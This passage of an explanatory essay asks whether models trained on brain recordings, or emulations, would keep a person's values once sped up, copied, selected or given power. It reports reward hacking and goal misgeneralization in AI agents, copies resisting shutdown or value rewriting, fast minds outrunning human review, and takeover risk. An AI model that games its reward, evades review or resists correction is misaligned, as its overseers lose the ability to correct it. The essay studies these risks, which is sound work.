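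In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents tended to gather every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. People can also come to value a means for its own sake, as when someone who saved out of necessity can't stop after becoming rich. A faithful model of that person should keep saving too, but a model of someone without this habit shouldn't acquire it just because money was short when the recordings were made.

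Agents went for the coin far more often when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents could find the coin anywhere after training with it placed randomly in the last fifth of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned the right goal by continuing to learn in the new levels, without any information about rewards there. So the failure can be prevented, but this was easy in CoinRun because the researchers knew which two goals to separate.

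More recent experiments suggest that the choice between such goals is hard to predict. One of Langosco's agents had learned to seek a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In Brown and Young's 2026 mazes, that preference was usually reversed. Anthropic's 2026 reward-seeking model showed that a large language model can also remain capable while pursuing its score in ways its developers never wanted.

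A brain model has an advantage over the CoinRun agents because it learns from more than actions and points. Recordings of a person playing CoinRun might show her eyes following the coin and her reward circuits responding when she got it, which would help to separate the two goals. But the recordings would have to cover those circuits, and the model would have to use their signals to choose its actions. Training might never make it use them if it could predict her moves just as well from the layout of the level.

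### Could a model inherit the brain's robustness?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) presents the more hopeful view that a network trained to reproduce the brain's activity might acquire some of the brain's robustness. Changes to a photograph that are invisible to a person can make an image-recognition network confidently label a chihuahua as a microwave. People aren't fooled in this way, and they can recognise a pink elephant without ever having seen one.

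There is some evidence that neural data can make networks more robust. In one experiment that the paper reviews, researchers trained an image-recognition network to match the activity of about 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, and its accuracy on noisy images rose by 22.5%. Studies with macaque neurons also found gains, including against deliberately misleading images. These networks were learning to classify images and used neural data only as an extra guide. The paper reports no known attempt, as of 2024, to train a network simply to imitate neural data on a large scale and then test its robustness.

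They simulated the transfer to see how it might work. An artificial network that was hard to fool stood in for the brain, and student networks learned from it. With the smallest training set, students that learned only the correct labels resisted attacks 45% of the time. Students that also matched the teacher's internal activity on ordinary examples resisted 62% of the time, although they had never seen an attack. So copying a system's internal activity can transfer abilities that aren't apparent from its recorded answers, which is encouraging for models trained on neural recordings.

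But students trained directly on misleading examples did better still, at 68%. In a further simulation with photographs, the benefit of matching internal activity shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise to that activity. Real brain recordings are noisy, and functional MRI is also coarse. The researchers conclude that the direct path from neural data to robustness is "rather narrow", though they hope that understanding the brain will inspire better algorithms.

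This doesn't conflict with Göring's result. A slightly altered photograph passes through the same visual circuits as the original, so a network that has copied those circuits well has a good chance of handling both. But when the rats lacked salt, a need they had never experienced before began to control their behavior. A network may not have learned about circuits that made no difference to the recordings it was trained on.

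Predicting sensory cortex well therefore doesn't test whether a model has captured motivation. Better perception would help a model act on its values, since the doctor's model can't comfort a frightened patient if it doesn't notice the fear. But the model could recognise fear behind a mask and in poor light without being motivated to comfort the patient.

Researchers could run a more relevant test based on the salt experiment. They would train a model on recordings of rats that had never lacked salt, then give it the bodily signals of salt deficiency and see whether it approached the lever. The model would need an input for those signals, and if they had hardly changed during the recordings, it would have learned almost nothing about how to respond to them.

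## What would running faster and being copied change?

Because the doctor's model is software, the clinic could run it five times faster than a brain or start ten thousand copies at once. Neither step changes the model's weights, but both affect what happens to its values afterwards.

### Speeding up the world as well

A brain model's next state depends on its current state, its input and its weights, not on how long the computer takes to compute each step. If developers speed up the model, its simulated body and its simulated surroundings by the same factor, every sight and sound arrives at the same step as before, so the model has the same thoughts in the same order and learns the same things.

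This works only in a closed simulation. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered giving uploads, his word for structural emulations, physical bodies that match their speed. A mind running about 260 times faster than usual could have a body 7 millimetres tall, with limbs small enough to keep up with its thoughts. But gravity would seem weaker. A cup dropped from what felt like a metre would seem to take about seven seconds to land, instead of half a second.

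Patients don't speed up when the model does, so a model that treats real people must either run at their pace or receive its input at the wrong times.

### Speeding up only the model

If a model of the doctor's brain runs at five times human speed, a patient's two-second hesitation seems to last ten seconds. If a ten-second silence in her recordings usually meant that someone was frightened, the model may treat nearly everyone as frightened.

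The delay also affects learning. Suppose the model uses a three-factor rule whose traces fade with a time constant of one second, and a patient smiles half a second after the model makes a kind remark. At normal speed, 61% of the remark's trace is left when the patient smiles. At five times normal speed, the smile comes after 2.5 seconds of the model's time, when only 8% is left. The remark then gets about a seventh of the credit it would get at normal speed, and whatever the model did while waiting for the smile gets more.

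The clinic could slow the model down for conversations and speed it up for paperwork. But if the model spends four hours a day with patients at normal speed and four hours on records at five times that speed, it experiences 20 hours of paperwork a day. The doctor split her day evenly between patients and records, and she might have become a different person on the model's schedule.

If the model runs at five times human speed all year, it goes through five years of learning and rollout, and its errors build up with each step, not with each hour on the clock. The people who might correct it still live at normal speed. If a colleague reviews its work once a month, the gaps between reviews grow like this:

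| Speed | Model time in one calendar year | Model time between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 month |
| 5 | 5 years | 5 months |
| 260 | 260 years | 22 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 83 years |

The last speed is Hanson's more recent guess for a typical copied worker, from an interview on the Jim Rutt Show. At that speed, the 12 years of the Dutch values survey would pass in under four and a half days. Within a couple of months the model would be older than any human has ever been, so there would be no human standard for how its values should have changed. Hanson suggested in 1994 that after a few hundred or a few thousand years, uploads might "go crazy in some now unknown way" or gradually lose the ability to learn, but nobody has evidence for or against this.

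Running faster also makes rare events more likely in any calendar year. In a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's later book, the economist Bryan Caplan calculated that if each generation of fast minds had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance of it happening in a single human year would be around 40%. If a model has a 0.5% chance of a serious change in values in each year of its own time, the chance per calendar year is 0.5% at human speed, 2.5% at five times human speed and 99% at a thousand times. This assumes that the risk stays constant and that nothing restores the original values.

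Some people want fast minds because they would get more done before a deadline. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, imagines a project with a four-year lead over its rivals. If it could run emulated researchers a thousand times faster, they would have four thousand years to design safety measures for advanced AI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online dialogue, discusses a similar hope. But the researchers' values would have to last for those four thousand years, and people outside would have only four years to correct them.

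### How fast could a model run?

A structural emulation could run at up to about five times real time, according to an estimate in a 2026 assessment of whole brain emulation. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all of its roughly 20,000 chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times real time, each step can take at most 20 microseconds. The arithmetic takes about 11, which leaves nine for the chips to communicate. At ten times real time, each step can take at most 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone.

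A recording-trained model need not have this limit, because it doesn't have to store every synapse or move in such short steps. The *NeuroWorld* model of brain scans advances 1.49 seconds at a time. If a computer ran each step in a hundredth of a second, the model would run 149 times faster than the brain it predicts. A small model would also be much easier to copy than a structural emulation. Ten thousand structural emulations would need about 200 million chips, twice the world stock that the analyst projected for the end of 2027.

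However, a small, fast model may not be reliable over long runs. The analyst guessed that developers could, with little compute, compress an emulation into a network that predicts a person's next few seconds, but was much less confident that this would work for predicting how the person's beliefs and memories develop over months or years.

### Sleep, hormones and other slow rhythms

The recordings show the doctor's slow rhythms only at human speed, when her body's daily cycle matches the sun's. In a faster model, the two cycles can differ. At five times human speed, if the network generates its own daily rhythm, each cycle takes 4.8 real hours. If it learned to rely on daylight instead, each day lasts 120 hours of its own time, and it stays awake for about 80 of them. The recordings are unlikely to show how the doctor treats people after 80 hours awake.

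Developers could simulate a sun that rises more often, as Hanson proposed for his tiny uploads. They might also be tempted to leave out sleep to get more work done. In people, sleep loss badly disrupts memory storage, so a model that learned to depend on sleep might learn differently without it.

Hormones are harder because many of them come from glands outside the brain. If nobody measured the doctor's stress hormones, the network has to infer their effects from her brain activity, and a model without a simulated body may have nothing to set their level. Hanson thought an upload with faulty hormonal regulation of emotions would probably go mad or attempt suicide. A subtler failure, such as irritability that never quite wears off, might be more dangerous because people could mistake it for the doctor's character.

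The 2023 dialogue sets out the standard argument for ignoring slow chemistry. People react so quickly that chemicals have no time to diffuse further than across a synapse, so any other signal involved must be electrical. One reader objected that most of what we care about takes more than five minutes. The objection is particularly strong for values, because forgiving someone may take a week and several nights' sleep, even though people can take offence in half a second.

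### Ten thousand copies agree

Suppose the clinic asks ten thousand copies of the doctor's model whether to hide a diagnosis from a frail patient, and every answer is yes. If the copies have the same weights, input and random numbers, the clinic has learned no more than it would from asking one.

Different recent experiences would make the copies less alike, but they would still share many flaws. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n similar voters is worth:

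n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between their votes. If γ is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent voters, a hundred are worth 4.8, and adding more never brings the total above five. The formula measures how steady the result of the vote is, but a steady result can still be wrong. Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time in 95% of cases, but only 20% of the time in the other 5%, a blind spot that all the copies share. One copy is then right 86.5% of the time overall. A vote among thousands raises this to 95% but can't raise it further, because the majority is almost always wrong in the blind spot.

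Even language models that aren't copies of each other often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. For two closely related models, the figure was 97%. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had made the models. When one model was used to grade the others, it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A copy of the doctor's model that supervised the other copies would probably do the same.

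A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

Panels of different models do better, but they can still share errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were never all wrong on any of 530 maths problems, and were all wrong on only six of 198 science problems. The researchers discounted two of the six after inspecting them. In the other four, the models had failed for the same reason, as when they all gave an energy per mole instead of per gram. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. A clinic would learn more from models of different doctors than from copies of one,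 but a flaw in the recording method, such as failing to measure hormones, could still affect them all.

Once the copies start learning in different clinics, they will diverge. Comparing them can then show which ones have changed unusually, but not how far they have all changed in the same direction. Suppose three copies score 6, 7 and 8 for patience after a year in which the doctor would have stayed at 9. Comparing the copies shows that they differ by a point or two, but not that they have lost two points on average. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) likewise argues that comparing the scores of AI agents in a group can reveal how their biases differ, but not the bias they share.

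Hanson also expected copies to try to differ from one another. He claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, and concluded that an upload with a million copies would try even harder to be different, including in its values. He gave no source for the claim about twins. Still, nobody's recordings include their reaction to meeting a million people who share their memories.

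### Selection without any copy changing

Suppose the ten thousand copies work in different clinics for a year and come to differ slightly. The managers then keep the 100 that saw the most patients and delete the rest. The managers never look at how patient the copies are, but copies that hurry people tend to see more of them (the correlation is 0.3).

If both are normally distributed, the top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for patients seen, and its members average 2.67. Their average for hurrying is the correlation times that number:

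0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80

So the 100 survivors hurry patients more than the original ten thousand did, by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, although the selection itself changed none of them. Keeping more copies reduces the shift:

| Share of copies kept | Average performance (standard deviations) | Average shift in hurrying (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 |
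| 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.01 |

A standard deviation here measures the spread among the copies, so if they have hardly diverged, even the largest shift in the table is small in practice. But the managers can copy the survivors back up to ten thousand, let them diverge as much as before and select again, which moves the average by another 0.8 standard deviations. After five rounds, the average is four standard deviations from where it started, probably further than any of the original ten thousand was.

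The managers could avoid the shift by choosing at random which copies to keep, or reduce it by keeping the best performers from both the more patient and the less patient copies. Either way, they would give up some performance, and for the second they would also need to know which trait to protect.

### Hanson's market for copied minds

Hanson's 1994 essay describes selection like this across a whole economy. In his example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer agrees to be copied as long as the copy would earn enough to make its life worth living. A few such lawyers are enough to flood the market. Wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept, and many of the remaining lawyers are copies of the one who accepts it. If this happens across professions, most of the population soon has the values of a few unusual people who would work for very little and be glad to exist. Further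 change then depends on how fast those people's values shift with age or hardship.

Human evolution takes many generations to do this, but copies need no childhood or training and inherit their original's values almost exactly. Hanson also expected investors to speed up the process by looking for capable people with "extreme and pliable values". He expected selection to favour uploads who regard the loss of one copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken evening. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* also describes a future in which uploads copy themselves and evolve in a direction he considers highly undesirable.

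Caplan thought Hanson hadn't taken selection far enough. Hanson often argues that copies of people will behave as people usually do. Caplan pointed out that employers would choose whom to copy, and expected them to pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who never complained. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he thought this would make at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book wrong. Hanson replied that docility didn't matter much to most of the book, and in *Caplan Debate Status* he found no reason to expect workers so docile that they lacked human-like personalities.

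Hanson is probably right that selection would leave recognisable people, since even the 100 hurried survivors differ from one another almost as much as the original copies did. But Caplan's point about who gets copied is a serious concern for brain models. If clinics mostly buy models of doctors who never refuse an extra shift, the models as a group may hold values that are rare among doctors, even if each model is perfectly faithful to its original.

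### Shulman's superorganism

Selection works on differences between copies, so one way to stop it is to keep the copies alike. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an owner could do this. The owner saves an emulation when it is rested and working at its best, then exhaustively tests the saved version's loyalties and motives. For each short task, the owner starts a copy from that version and deletes it when the task is done, before its values can change much.

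Running many copies for a short time can produce a lot of work while each copy changes very little. A million copies that run for an hour each do about 114 years of work, but no copy gains more than an hour of experience beyond the version the owner tested.

Most people would object to being deleted after an hour, but Shulman describes groups of related emulations, which he calls "superorganisms", whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that such groups would be so productive that they could outbid other emulations for computing power and come to dominate an unregulated market. Because every member would have the same tested values, they could also coordinate without laws or contracts.

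In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that the advantage would be so large. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things and may be hard to merge back into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Property rights and contracts already let people with different values cooperate, and an emulation could agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it. Hanson accepts that workers in the same line of work might all be copies of one highly trained emulation and would find it somewhat easier to agree, but he sees no reason for this to spread across a whole civilisation.

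The dispute depends partly on how much of the world's work can be done in an hour by someone who remembers nothing of the day before. In a comment on Caplan's review, Hanson noted that workers in many jobs learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. A doctor, for example, treats patients better when she remembers their earlier visits.

Shulman allows for this by letting the owner save a new version after a copy has learned something useful. But the new version also keeps any change in values that came with the learning and passes it on to every later copy. He also suggests trying different training methods on thousands or millions of copies and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. That would bring back the selection that the resets prevented, and copies made from a single template would start out with no variety among them.

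The saved state may give a narrow picture of the person. The salt-starved rats showed that what an animal wants depends on its condition. If a doctor is copied at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep, the copy never gets tired or hungry, so it may lack the sympathy she feels for exhausted patients when she is exhausted herself. Resets can also keep the copy's values from changing when they ought to. If the doctor lost a patient through haste, she might be more careful for the rest of her career, but a copy that made the same mistake would be reset by the evening, and the next morning's copy would be no more careful.

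## Would human motives hold under great power, even in a perfect copy?

Suppose the doctor's model does so well at the clinic that the government puts it in charge of every hospital in the country, and later of the national budget. Perfect copying wouldn't make this safe. The doctor has never run anything larger than a ward, and if she would abuse that much power, so would a perfect copy.

| | The doctor would use the power well | The doctor would abuse it |
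|---|---|---|
| The model responds as she would | Faithful and safe | Faithful and dangerous |
| The model responds differently | Copying failure, possibly dangerous | Copying failure, possibly a lucky one |

A model with stable values, as defined earlier, falls somewhere in the top row. Its safety there depends on how power affects people.

### What happens when researchers hand out power

History is a poor guide to how power affects motives, because people who are already ruthless may be more likely to seek and gain power. To find out what power itself does, researchers have to assign it at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, randomly assigned power to students at a Swiss business school.

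In their first experiment, 162 students acted as leaders and decided how to divide real money with anonymous followers in the same room. In the simplest version, the leader began with 220 points and a single follower with 190. The leader could leave this alone, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which brought them 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total. A statistical model fitted to the results gave these chances of a leader making a selfish choice:

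| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment had 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions. Beforehand, the participants voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers announced the result, so every leader knew what the others expected. Then 72 of the leaders received two more followers after the fifth decision and the extra option after the tenth, while the other 96 kept the same power throughout. Among leaders who had not voted for the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never made a selfish choice in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

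So power changed what the students did, but it may not have changed what they valued. Suppose breaking the agreed norm feels as bad to one student as losing 80 points. She will refuse to break it for 50 points and agree for 150, with the same values in both cases. Adding followers spread the harm without increasing the leader's gain, so that three people lost 20 points each instead of one person losing 60. A student who mainly dislikes hurting any one person badly would find the smaller losses easier to impose.

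Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge the problem of spread-out harm and suggest a cleaner test. Researchers could keep a leader's options for treating one follower the same while giving the leader more power elsewhere. If the leader began to treat that follower worse, power would have affected more than the leader's options.

Some earlier work supports the idea that power reveals aims people already have. According to Bendahan and colleagues, DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that power made people more self-interested if being moral mattered little to their identity. Chen and colleagues found something similar in 2001 for people who treat relationships as exchanges of favours.

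The Swiss results fit this only partly. The effect of power on the growth of selfish choices was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. But students who scored well on an honesty questionnaire behaved better only at the start, and gaining power affected them about as much as it affected the others. The experiment had 168 leaders, so it could easily have missed a modest protective effect of honesty, and the testosterone result also needs confirmation. Mead (2018) stresses that not everyone misuses power, and examines whether power makes some people more narcissistic, particularly by giving them a sense of entitlement.

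In many other experiments on power, participants write about a time when they had power over someone, instead of being given power, and researchers then observe how they behave. If the comparison group writes about a time when someone had power over them, any difference between the groups could come from feeling powerful or from feeling powerless. Other researchers have questioned whether these effects replicate. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) investigated whether the effects depend on how easily the memory comes to mind.

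The method is a form of social priming, in which a small cue is supposed to change later behaviour, and social priming has a poor replication record. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues reviewed 70 close replications in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* and found that only 17% gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. That review is only indirect evidence about power. Several replications and meta-analyses have also failed to support "power posing", the claim that an expansive posture affects hormones and risk-taking (von Hippel, 2022). This evidence is indirect too, because a posture gives no one power over other people.

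The Swiss experiments are better evidence because the leaders controlled real money, but their role was still very far from running a country. The first experiment took about 15 minutes, leaders in the second earned $59 on average, and no leader had more than three followers. Going from one follower to three raised the chance of a selfish choice by 22 percentage points. This trend can't be extended to millions of people, because at the same rate the chance would pass 100% at the seventh follower.

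The experiments could also overstate the danger, because the student leaders were anonymous and faced no risk of punishment. Most real leaders have to worry about courts, journalists and rivals. A model with enough power might not, and in that respect it would be more like the students than like a prime minister. But the students had no time to get used to power, and no followers who flattered them for years in the hope of a favour, so the experiments could instead understate the danger.

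### Decent people in unfamiliar situations

The doctor could also do harm without becoming selfish. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that people have safety problems similar to those of machine learning systems, because people's moral judgements also developed in a narrow range of conditions. If someone gains great power very quickly, their moral development may not keep up, and their values may give what Dai calls "essentially random answers".

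The doctor learned to be kind to one patient at a time. As head of the health system, she would have to deny treatment to people she would never meet so that others could have it. If she kept doing everything possible for whoever was in front of her, many more people might die, even though she was acting from the same kindness as before.

In a stranger example from Dai, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally produced creatures that seem conscious. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Few people have reliable instincts about these questions. Leaving the game on isn't automatically the safe choice, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

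He also worries about options and arguments that are attractive for bad reasons. A powerful person could ask capable AI assistants to find whatever she would like most, and they might find something like an extremely addictive video game, or a wrong moral argument that she can't resist. Other people's AI systems might search for such arguments on purpose. An attacker can easily check whether a target has changed her mind, but it is much harder for a defender to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

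One critic replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is unusual, so they needn't trust their first reaction. Human reasoning has also worked fairly well in environments very unlike the ones people evolved in. Another critic thought reasoning was the more dangerous part, since someone with a grand theory of society may conclude that a class of people has to die, and have only a gut feeling that this is wrong. Dai came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other. These checks fail when both go wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way towards what they already want. He suggests that Nazism and cults may be examples of people exploiting such failures.

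The argument is an analogy with no experiments behind it, so we can't use it to estimate how often the doctor would go wrong. The critics are right that people have coped with cities and modern medicine. But the doctor's model, unlike those people, would not have generations to adjust and could impose its mistakes on everyone at once.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that make them unreliable. They think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. If so, a copy could be dangerous even if its values stayed within the ordinary human range.

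### Is a copied person more trustworthy than an AI?

The main argument for trusting a copy of a person is that it would already have human motives, so nobody would have to work out how to specify them. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* raises the possibility that a human upload would have a better guarantee of alignment than a large language model. People also know a lot about how other people behave. They can guess how the doctor would react to flattery or loneliness, and they could choose to record someone with a long history of decency.

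Choosing carefully would help, but the Swiss experiment gives a reason not to rely on it. Leaders passed its test if they never chose selfishly in ten rounds of a small game, and 47% passed with low power, compared with 19% with more power. The researchers assigned power at random, so the two groups should have been alike. If everyone who passed with more power would also have passed with less, then only about four in ten of those who passed with low power (19 ÷ 47) would have passed with more. The game is a poor measure of whether someone would become a tyrant, but it does show that good behaviour under little power was an unreliable sign of good behaviour under slightly more.

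Developers could instead record someone who has held considerable power and used it well, such as a judge or the head of a large hospital. That would be better evidence, though only about power on that scale.

The analyst who assessed whole brain emulation in 2026 doubted that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI system. The analyst argued that even a perfect emulation might not stay trustworthy in the extremely unusual circumstances it would meet. The analyst also argued that by the time such an emulation existed, developers would have put far more effort into aligning and testing AI systems, and could see more of what happens inside them.

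AI systems would also face unusual circumstances, outside the conditions of their training, so the question is whether they or a copied person would fail more often or more badly. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new case. This favours the copied person, at least in situations that people have some experience of, but nobody has experience of a doctor governing a country through ten thousand copies of herself.

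The point about inspection is weaker for a recording-trained model than for a structural emulation. Researchers could search the model for meaningful features, as they did to find the toxic persona in GPT-4o, but they might find it harder to work out what each feature meant because the model might not produce text. Testing has limits in AI systems too, since the retrained language models misbehaved only when given certain cues.

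Carlsmith also questions whether a safe AI needs human-like motives. He thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse harmful ways of gaining power, and a system might do this for reasons no human would have. He doesn't want AI systems that pursue their own vision of the future as hard as they can. Such a system could be disastrous if its human values were slightly flawed, and it might seize control even if they were perfect.

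Faithful copying has a drawback on this view because, as Carlsmith points out, people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. The doctor would presumably object if someone tried to switch her off or rewrite her values, so a faithful model of her would too. Its developers could train it to accept both, but then it would no longer be faithful to her. An AI system that isn't copied from a human could accept both from the start, but developers don't yet know how to instil that willingness reliably. Carlsmith also considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to turn down power.

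Dai suggests a more limited role for emulated people. An emulation could live in a safe, familiar virtual world with friends, and a separate AI would ultimately take its goals from the conclusions the emulation reached there. This would protect the emulation from sudden power and from manipulation. One objection is that the emulation would be judging situations it had never experienced. A defender answered that it could choose to have those experiences once it felt ready. The arrangement would also keep a model trained on neural recordings closer to the conditions in which they were made, but the outcome would then depend on the AI that acted on its conclusions.

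### Power that nobody has recorded

With a recording-trained model, even the doctor's own response to great power is partly a guess. Suppose two doctors could each gain something worth 10 points to them by abusing their position. One would feel so guilty that it would cost her 20 points. The other would feel no guilt, but has a 50% chance of getting caught, which would cost her 40 points, so her expected cost is also 20. Both behave impeccably. Then they gain so much power that nobody can punish them:

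| | Appeal of abuse with ordinary power | Appeal of abuse when nobody can punish them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor restrained by guilt | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Doctor restrained by fear | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

A network that has only seen the doctors refuse could confuse guilt with fear, as with the sweets and the praise at the market stall. Its copy of the doctor with a conscience might become a tyrant, or its copy of the frightened one might look trustworthy. Recordings of their brains might show the difference between guilt and fear, but training might not make the network use it. Most real people probably feel some of both and don't know how much of each.

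Researchers could record the doctor while she played a game like the Swiss one, in which selfish leaders can't be caught. That would give the network some relevant data, though only about small sums and a few followers. Researchers could also put her in charge of a simulated country, but she would know it wasn't real. Bendahan and colleagues warn that imagining power isn't necessarily the same as having it.

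Nobody can record a person using power that no one has ever held, so a model trained on recordings would have to extrapolate. Such models are often unreliable outside the conditions they learned from. A structural emulation might need to extrapolate less, but it would still do whatever the doctor would do with that power. If a recording-trained model in charge of the country began to abuse its position, nobody could tell whether it had failed to copy the doctor or was doing what she would have done.

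## How could a change in values be detected and prevented?

When the stakes are low, researchers could test whether a model is a faithful copy by giving the original brain the same experience as the model and comparing the two. Nobody has yet run this test on a model trained on neural recordings, but a mouse would be a good first subject.

### Comparing a model with its original

Researchers would record a mouse's brain activity, fit a model to the recordings and measure what the mouse and the model prefer. Both would then go through the same new experience, such as a month in which one of two feeding corners often delivers an unpleasant puff of air. The researchers would have to choose the corner on each trial, because the experiences of the mouse and the model would soon differ if they chose freely. Afterwards, the mouse and the model would choose freely again.

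A mouse's choices vary from day to day even when nothing has happened to it. Suppose the mouse picks the left corner 80% of the time, and repeated tests a few days apart typically differ by 6 percentage points. The month of air puffs lowers its preference to 50%. Four models might give these results:

| Model | Before | After | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 54% | It changed as the mouse did, within the mouse's normal variation |
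| B | 80% | 79% | It started out accurate but learned nothing |
| C | 80% | 20% | It started out accurate but overreacted |
| D | 68% | 39% | It started out inaccurate but changed by the right amount |

If the air puffs had hardly bothered the mouse, model B would have looked as good as model A. The new experience therefore has to change the animal noticeably, and the test should include a model with frozen weights as a control. The researchers should also put other mice through the same month. If model A resembles those mice as closely as it resembles the mouse it was modeled on, it has captured how mice in general change.

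Model A could still be wrong about what the mouse wants. The researchers could check by changing how much the mouse values an outcome, a method psychologists call outcome devaluation. Suppose the left corner supplies pellets and the right one supplies sugar water. The mouse eats as many pellets as it likes, then chooses between the corners while both dispensers are empty, so it can't learn anything new from tasting. If it goes right, its choice depends on what pellets are worth to it now. If it keeps going left, it is probably acting from habit. The model should make the same choice as the mouse, so it needs an input for fullness, just as a model of the salt-starved rats would need one for salt.

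Another test separates rewards that used to come together, like the sweets and praise at the market stall. The doctor's patients usually thank her when they recover. Researchers could arrange some weeks in which recovered patients had no chance to thank her, and others in which patients thanked her for treatment that had done nothing:

| | Effort when patients recover without thanks | Effort when patients give thanks without recovering |
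|---|---|---|
| Doctor who cares about recovery | Stays high | Falls |
| Model that learned to seek thanks | Falls | Stays high |
| Model that learned to value both equally | Falls somewhat | Falls somewhat |

The doctor also learns from these tests, and after several weeks without thanks, she may come to expect ingratitude. Researchers can start every test from a fresh copy of the model, but they can't undo what the doctor has learned. At least one copy should therefore take the tests in the same order as she does, without being reset between them.

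A questionnaire on the first day would take much less effort than these tests, but it can't replace them. People or models in any of the table's three rows could say they care about their patients. Two learners with very different learning rates could also give identical answers until something changed. A questionnaire is still useful for the "before" measurement.

Even good tests can miss rare behaviour. A model that betrays a confidence in 1% of consultations has a 5% chance of betraying none in 300 consultations (0.99³⁰⁰). At that rate, ten thousand copies each seeing 20 patients a day would betray 2,000 confidences a day. Comparing the model with the doctor it was trained on is also slow, because she would have to live for ten years before anyone could check whether its values still matched hers after that time. A mouse lives for only about two years, so researchers could follow one for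 most of its life.

### Tests for emulations

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a much broader set of tests for structural emulations to help people decide how much detail an emulation needs, such as how finely it should divide up time. They measure fidelity by how closely the emulation's results match the person's, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

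Some of their tests compare the activity of simulated neurons with that of real ones. Others cover mazes, memory, language, planning, personal memories and the person's professional skills. The tests of social understanding and helpful behaviour come closest to measuring values. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test also measures learning from outcomes, because participants have to change how they sort cards when the feedback changes. But that learning takes minutes, and participants are only told whether each choice was right, so a model could sort cards exactly as the doctor does and still respond differently to a year of night shifts.

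The tests therefore cover motivation only marginally and long-term learning hardly at all. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". They expect a person's needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading, because leaving a biological body is such a radical change, and they see this as a reason to run the first tests immediately afterwards. Testing this early is sensible for finding faults in the copy, but it measures values before they have had time to drift.

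If this shift occurs, it also complicates the direct comparison. The doctor's model may change because it learns badly, or because it has discovered that it is software, a discovery that might have changed her too. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the comparison in mice, since a mouse model presumably can't understand that it is software.

One of their suggestions, comparing an emulation with versions that use different technical settings, would work well for models trained on recordings. Developers could do this even after the person has died, by fitting several networks to the same recordings from different random starting points and then giving them all the same new experience. If the networks begin with the same preferences and end with different ones, the recordings don't determine how the person would have changed. Ending with the same preferences would prove less, since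 the networks could all be wrong in the same way.

### Frozen weights and resets

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the model's weights and regularly return its activity to a saved state. This can stop gradual drift. In the earlier example of a disposition m that drifted from caring to indifference, m fell below zero after about 170 steps. A reset every ten steps would keep it at about 0.79 or higher.

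The drawback is that the model remembers nothing from before the last reset. Many language models already have this limitation. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, a model normally won't remember a discussion with someone in their next conversation.

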